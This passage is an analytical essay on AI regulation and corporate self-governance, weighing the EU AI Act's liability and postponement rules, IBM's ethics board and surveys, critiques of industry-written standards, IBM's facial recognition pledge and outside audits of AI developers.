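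A defender of the Act can reply that it regulates development as well as use. The software company must check the training data and tell the bank about the system's limits, and the developer of a general-purpose model must inform the companies that build on it. Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance.

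The bank can learn a good deal without inspecting the model's internals. It could submit the same application with an age of 35 and again with an age of 62, then compare the scores. This test would miss a system that infers age from something else, such as how long the applicant has held a bank account, so the bank should also compare approvals and repayments across age groups. A difference would be a reason to question the software company, though it would not prove unlawful discrimination, since age can affect the time left to repay a mortgage.

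This reply is convincing for credit scoring, where the bank sees thousands of similar decisions and can measure the results. It is less convincing when a customer uses a general-purpose model for many different tasks, because serious failures may be too rare for ordinary monitoring to catch, so the developer's duties matter more. IBM's idea of shared accountability is sensible in both cases, provided that each company answers for what it can check or repair.

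### The law in December 2026

A company that breaks the Act's rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act does not compensate victims, so none of the fine goes to the rejected applicant.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, allowed courts to presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A new Product Liability Directive will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone.

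An applicant marked down for her age must therefore rely mainly on national law or data protection law. She would probably sue the bank, because it made the decision and she may not know who supplied the system. The bank could then try to recover its losses from the software company under their contract. No uniform EU liability rule supports IBM's aim of holding both companies accountable in this case.

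The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. That was also the Act's general starting date, which lawmakers kept when they amended the Act that summer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

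IBM foresaw much of this in 2021, when it asked for more than 24 months so that standards would be ready and the bodies that assess high-risk systems could hire and train staff. Friedrich warned in September 2025 that some standards might be late and that many drafts were too complex for industry to implement. He explained what a delay would legally require but did not call for one. In February 2026, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called postponement urgent, but IBM has made no known public statement for or against the 2026 delay.

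The postponement could affect the bank's applicants even after the new dates have passed. If the software company sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the system after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. If correcting the age bias counts as such a change, the company could save money by leaving the bias in place.

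## Company self-governance and the critics of industry-led rules

The AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a bank's loan applicants depend partly on what the bank and its software supplier choose to check. Mantas argued in 2019 that companies should govern their own AI because the technology moves faster than the law. He also sat on the board that governs AI at IBM, then called the AI Ethics Board and now the Responsible Technology Board.

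### How IBM reviews a use of AI

IBM gave the board its mandate in 2019. Two years later it had about 20 members, all department leaders, according to Insurance Journal's *How Big Tech Ethics Panels Are Putting Brakes on AI* (2021), a Reuters report. Reed, in *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, outlines the review process, drawing on a case study by the research firm Gartner. Suppose an IBM team wants to build a system that ranks job applicants for a client:

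1. A "focal point", the employee who handles ethical concerns in that business unit, looks at the proposal first. This person asks what the system is for, who will use it, whether it could cause harm or violate anyone's rights, and what the board decided in earlier cases.
2. If the risk is low, the focal point can deal with the case without the board.
3. If the risk is higher, the proposal gets a formal risk assessment and goes to the board. Some uses are on a list that always requires the board's approval.
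4. The board can set conditions, which IBM calls guardrails, or refuse.

A committee of senior executives oversees the board and helps set the amount of risk that IBM will tolerate.

The process closely resembles the one IBM proposed for other companies in 2020, and it has a similar weakness. The focal point works in the business unit that wants the project, so they may feel some pressure to rate it as low-risk.

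*AI ethics in action*, published by the IBM Institute for Business Value in April 2022, says the board has formal authority to enforce its decisions on IBM's products, client work, hiring and pay. The board has used this authority at least once. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it declined a client's request to adapt facial recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. It decided that manual checks would do the job with less intrusion on privacy.

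According to IBM (2023), the board makes the results of its reviews available to all employees. The public gets only principles, white papers, a free catalogue of AI risks and, since February 2025, a description of the company's governance that IBM (2025) published after signing a set of international safety commitments in Seoul. The board's five-year report, from IBM (2024), describes the review process but does not give the number of proposals that the board has reviewed, changed or refused. The current co-chairs, Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi, compare governance at IBM to the brakes on a car, which "give us the ability to drive faster". Figures on refusals would show how often the board also uses those brakes to stop a proposal.

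Mantas praised the board in tributes that IBM collected for the board's fifth anniversary. He wrote that it had provided "a compass and beacon to translate ethical concepts into implementable actions", and he predicted that IBM's ethical use of AI would one day be taught through case studies. As a board member and senior executive, he could judge whether the board helped IBM's staff. But he gave no example of a decision it had changed, and his tribute is weak evidence that the board protects people outside IBM.

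### What IBM's own surveys found

For *AI ethics in action*, the institute and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,200 executives in 22 countries between May and July 2021. More than half of their organisations had publicly endorsed common principles of AI ethics, but fewer than a quarter had put them into operation. Fewer than 20% of the executives strongly agreed that their organisation's practice matched its principles.

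That last figure does not mean that 80% admitted to falling short. IBM's *88% de los líderes de América Latina reconoce la importancia* (2022), a regional press release about the same study, reports that 81% of North American executives and 66% of Latin American ones said that practice matched or exceeded principle. These percentages probably include people who agreed less strongly. Counting them makes the gap between principle and practice smaller, but executives have an obvious reason to rate their own companies favorably.

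In a press release reproduced in AIwire's *Responsibility for AI Ethics Shifts from Tech Silo to Broader Executive Champions* (2022), Mantas said there had been "little progress across the industry" in building AI ethics into companies' practices. He concluded that companies should adopt a governance model and apply ethical principles from a system's design onwards, but he did not ask for a law.

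The same study also gives some reason to doubt that leaders' confidence is a good measure of progress, since practice had plainly not improved as much as confidence between 2018 and 2021. The share of directors who felt prepared to act on AI ethics rose from 45%, probably the figure Mantas had cited in his 2019 article, to 71%. Among chief executives it rose from 20% to 79%.

In September 2026, after Mantas had retired, Censuswide, a polling company working for IBM, surveyed 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. IBM presents the study as covering Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but the sample includes no African country. The main results appear in IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026).

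| What executives reported | Share |
|---|---|
| An AI incident reached the board or top executives in the past year | 80% |
| The organisation changed its AI policy or framework in response (among those with such an incident) | 40% |
| Someone at board level has formal responsibility for AI risk | 98% |
| AI governance is designed to scale with the use of AI agents | 37% |
| The board has reviewed an estimate of the financial risk from gaps in AI governance | 37% |
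| The organisation presses ahead within agreed risk limits when deployment outpaces governance | 56% |
| The organisation delays deployment until governance is ready | 33% |
| The organisation requires independent assurance or certification of suppliers' AI | 13% |

The 80% figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because an incident could be anything from a faulty decision to a security breach. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, points out that the figure comes from executives' reports, which nobody audited. A company may also have fixed a fault by changing its software or retraining its staff without changing its policy.

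The contrast between formal responsibility and actual control is more worrying. Almost every organisation had assigned AI risk to someone at board level, but only 17% of respondents said the chief information or technology officer answers for harm done by an AI agent, and that was the most common choice. In a global IBM (2026) study of 2,000 technology executives, released in June, two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers similarly said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

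### Self-governance or binding law?

The 2021 and 2026 surveys show that many large companies adopt principles and assign responsibility well before they build matching controls. The surveys covered different countries and used different questions, so they cannot show whether self-governance has improved.

A supporter of self-governance could reply that a law would not fix this, because a bank that doesn't know who is in charge of its AI agents will probably comply badly with a statute too. Company panels can also be stricter than the law. In October 2020, an ethics committee at Google's cloud business unanimously rejected a financial firm's proposal to use AI to assess creditworthiness, because a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. The committee then ruled out all such deals until researchers had made progress on bias. The AI Act allows credit scoring, subject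 to conditions.

But Google's refusal bound only Google, and the firm it turned down could ask another supplier. Bill Foster, a US congressman interviewed for the same Reuters report, said that companies asked to give up profits for the good of society will bring up their shareholders and competitors. A law removes much of that worry because it binds competitors too.

The 2026 survey offers some evidence that law changes how companies behave. In the EU, 41% of executives said they were speeding up investment in governance before the high-risk duties take effect, and another 35% said they had structured plans and were on schedule. British executives most often named the expectations of their industry's regulator as the reason for such investment. Some of these companies might have spent the money anyway, and spending doesn't guarantee that a system treats people fairly, but the legal deadline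 seems to have prompted many companies that could have acted years earlier.

I think the surveys modestly favour binding law for uses that can seriously harm people, with companies carrying it out through self-governance. This is compatible with Mantas's 2019 advice but harder to reconcile with the view, common in industry at the time, that good conduct could make much of the law unnecessary.

### Ethics guidelines and the delay of law

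The philosopher Thomas Metzinger attacked that view as a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wrote the ethics guidelines that Mantas cites. In April 2019, he called the process "ethics washing" in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. He argued that industry cultivates ethical debate to delay or prevent effective regulation. Metzinger had worked on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out, and he objected that the final guidelines had softened them.

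His account of the group's make-up is well supported. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung write that about half of its 52 members came from industry. Both had inside knowledge, Yeung as a member and Smuha as the group's coordinator. IBM's Francesca Rossi was also a member. Smuha and Yeung add that the Commission was resisting calls for new legislation when it convened the group, while industry warned that law would stifle innovation.

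The guidelines did not prevent a law and may have helped to produce one. In June 2019, two months after publishing them, the same group recommended new legal safeguards, including mandatory assessments for some private companies. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised legislation. Smuha and Yeung acknowledge that nobody can know whether the group persuaded her, but its seven ethical requirements shaped the duties that the Commission then proposed for high-risk systems. Metzinger's charge may explain why Europe began with voluntary guidelines, but it does not fit the group's later recommendation of legal safeguards.

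### Liam Benham and regulatory capture

Krishna has warned that licensing AI would lead to regulatory capture. Critics of industry-led rules make the same charge against large technology companies, and they could cite a remark by Liam Benham, who ran IBM's government relations in Europe. In an interview with the consultancy Brunswick Group, probably in 2019, he said that "the onus is on companies" to prove that heavy regulation is not needed. He also advised companies to work with policymakers on alternatives to regulation, and gave the example of a code of conduct for cloud computing that IBM and other firms had spent four years developing with the Commission.

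A critic could object that a company that behaves well to avoid a law has less reason to continue once the threat has passed. Firms that help write an industry code may also leave out the rules that would burden them most.

Benham was talking about technology in general and about excessive regulation, and he accepted that repeated bad behaviour needs targeted rules. He also set companies a demanding test by putting the burden of proof on them. Judging by IBM's own survey two years later, they had not passed it, since fewer than a quarter of organisations had put AI ethics into operation.

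IBM's record with the AI Act suggests influence but falls short of capture, since lawmakers mostly refused its most commercially important request.

### Self-assessment and technical standards

The AI Act itself relies heavily on companies to govern themselves, so self-governance and law are not entirely separate options. Smuha and Yeung describe the Act as "meta-regulation", in which the law sets broad goals and requires each company to build internal controls that meet them. A company selling credit-scoring software, for example, can assess its own product, declare that it complies and put it on the market without an outside check. Biometric identification is the main exception among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III.

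Smuha and Yeung think this will protect people poorly. They cite research by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan comparing toy safety in the United States, which requires independent testing, with toy safety in the EU, which lets manufacturers certify their own toys. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. Recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look for dangerous toys, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of self-certification, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss entirely.

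Their other main example shows that an outside assessor may not be enough. A reputable German certifier approved breast implants that the company PIP had filled with industrial silicone, and about 40,000 women in France received them. PIP had chosen a type of inspection that required the certifier to audit the company's quality management system but not to examine the implants.

IBM has supported using technical standards to show compliance, and there is a reasonable case for self-assessment. The developer knows its system best. If public officials had to approve every high-risk system before sale, they would need a large, expert staff, and the EU has already postponed these duties partly because national authorities were not ready. A company that makes a false declaration also risks a heavy fine, but a fine deters only if somebody is likely to discover the breach. Smuha and Yeung note that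 authorities generally need a reason to suspect a risk before they evaluate a system. Random inspections of self-certified products would address much of this problem and cost less than approving each product in advance.

Critics also object to the role companies play in writing the technical standards. A provider that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so anyone who disagrees must prove otherwise. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half of the members of the committee drafting these standards worked for companies or consultancies, including IBM. Smuha and Yeung write that few campaign groups can afford to take part and that the engineers who dominate such bodies are seldom trained in fundamental rights.

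This matters because some of the questions are more legal and moral than technical. An engineer can measure how much less often a credit-scoring system approves older applicants, but that measurement doesn't settle how large a gap is acceptable.

Industry can fairly answer that standards written without the people who build AI systems would be unworkable. Companies also do not always get their way. In 2025, IBM's Friedrich complained that many drafts were too complex to implement. The need for workable standards is a good reason to include engineers from IBM, but it does not justify giving companies and their consultants most of the seats. Publicly funding consumer groups and human rights lawyers to attend would be a modest remedy.

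### IBM's commercial interest

IBM sells compliance software and advice on the AI Act to help with the problem its surveys describe. The software, watsonx.governance, now includes the board's catalogue of AI risks, and IBM advertises the software and the advice below its own history of the board. *AI ethics in action*, which Rossi, the board's co-chair, wrote with two others, warns that relying on compliance alone could be a "gamble".

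IBM's survey figures could still be accurate even though it sells AI governance tools. It would need to know its customers' weaknesses to sell them anything useful, and it uses its own governance tools internally. Nor does it clearly benefit from weak law, since a demanding AI Act creates more customers for compliance software. IBM is probably biased towards rules that companies can satisfy with documents and software, because it sells both. Its surveys are most credible on figures that embarrass its customers and least credible when they link AI ethics to better business results.

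The critics discussed here target companies, the Commission and the standards bodies, and none is known to have addressed Mantas by name. The commercial objection applies most closely to him, because the consulting business he ran sold this kind of advice.

### Facial recognition

IBM's clearest act of self-governance, which no law required, came on 8 June 2020, two weeks after the murder of George Floyd. Krishna told members of Congress that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020).

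Three years later, IBM signed a contract with Britain's Home Office for a system that matches fingerprints and faces. Wilding contrasts the contract with the 2020 pledge in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics and general purpose fear* reports that the contract was worth £54.7 million and covered immigration control, passports and visas, and police investigations. Reports differ on when face matching was due to start. UKAuthority's *Home Office picks IBM for biometrics matcher* lists it among the initial functions, but the contract notice quoted in Naked Capitalism's *IBM Reneges On Its Post-George Floyd Pledge to Abandon Facial Recognition Business* (2023) puts it in a later stage.

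Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International objected to one-to-many matching, which compares a face with a whole database to identify the person. He said no use of it was compatible with human rights law, according to TechSpot's *IBM vowed to dial back facial recognition tech*. IBM answered that the work was "consistent with our 2020 commitment on facial recognition", according to WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023).

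IBM can reasonably argue that the contract fits the wording of its 2020 letter, because a system built for one government department is not a general-purpose product, and checking a suspect's photograph against police records is different from scanning a crowd. But many people who read the letter probably thought that IBM was leaving the business of identifying faces for the police. The letter did not define mass surveillance, and IBM itself decided that the contract was consistent with its promise. No known public record shows whether the ethics board reviewed the contract.

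A law would have supplied a definition and someone outside IBM to apply it, but it might not have stopped the contract, because the customer was a government that wanted the system. The AI Act does not bind the Home Office, and even within the EU it permits some police use of facial recognition. Self-governance remains useful because a company can refuse work that the law allows, as IBM's board did during the pandemic. But the company can later narrow its promise, and nobody outside has the power to object.

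### Outside auditors

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month, according to Reuters. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX; IBM is not among them. The six made the commitment under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September.

In *Responsible Use of Technology*, Ganapini (2021) praised IBM's approach to AI ethics and disclosed that she was working with a research team led by Rossi. She still concluded that companies can be fully trustworthy only with independent oversight and clear legislation.

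The accord provides part of the first and none of the second. The companies choose their own auditors, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. An auditor who only reads a developer's safety documents could repeat the mistake of PIP's certifier, so the value of the audits depends largely on whether auditors can test the models themselves.
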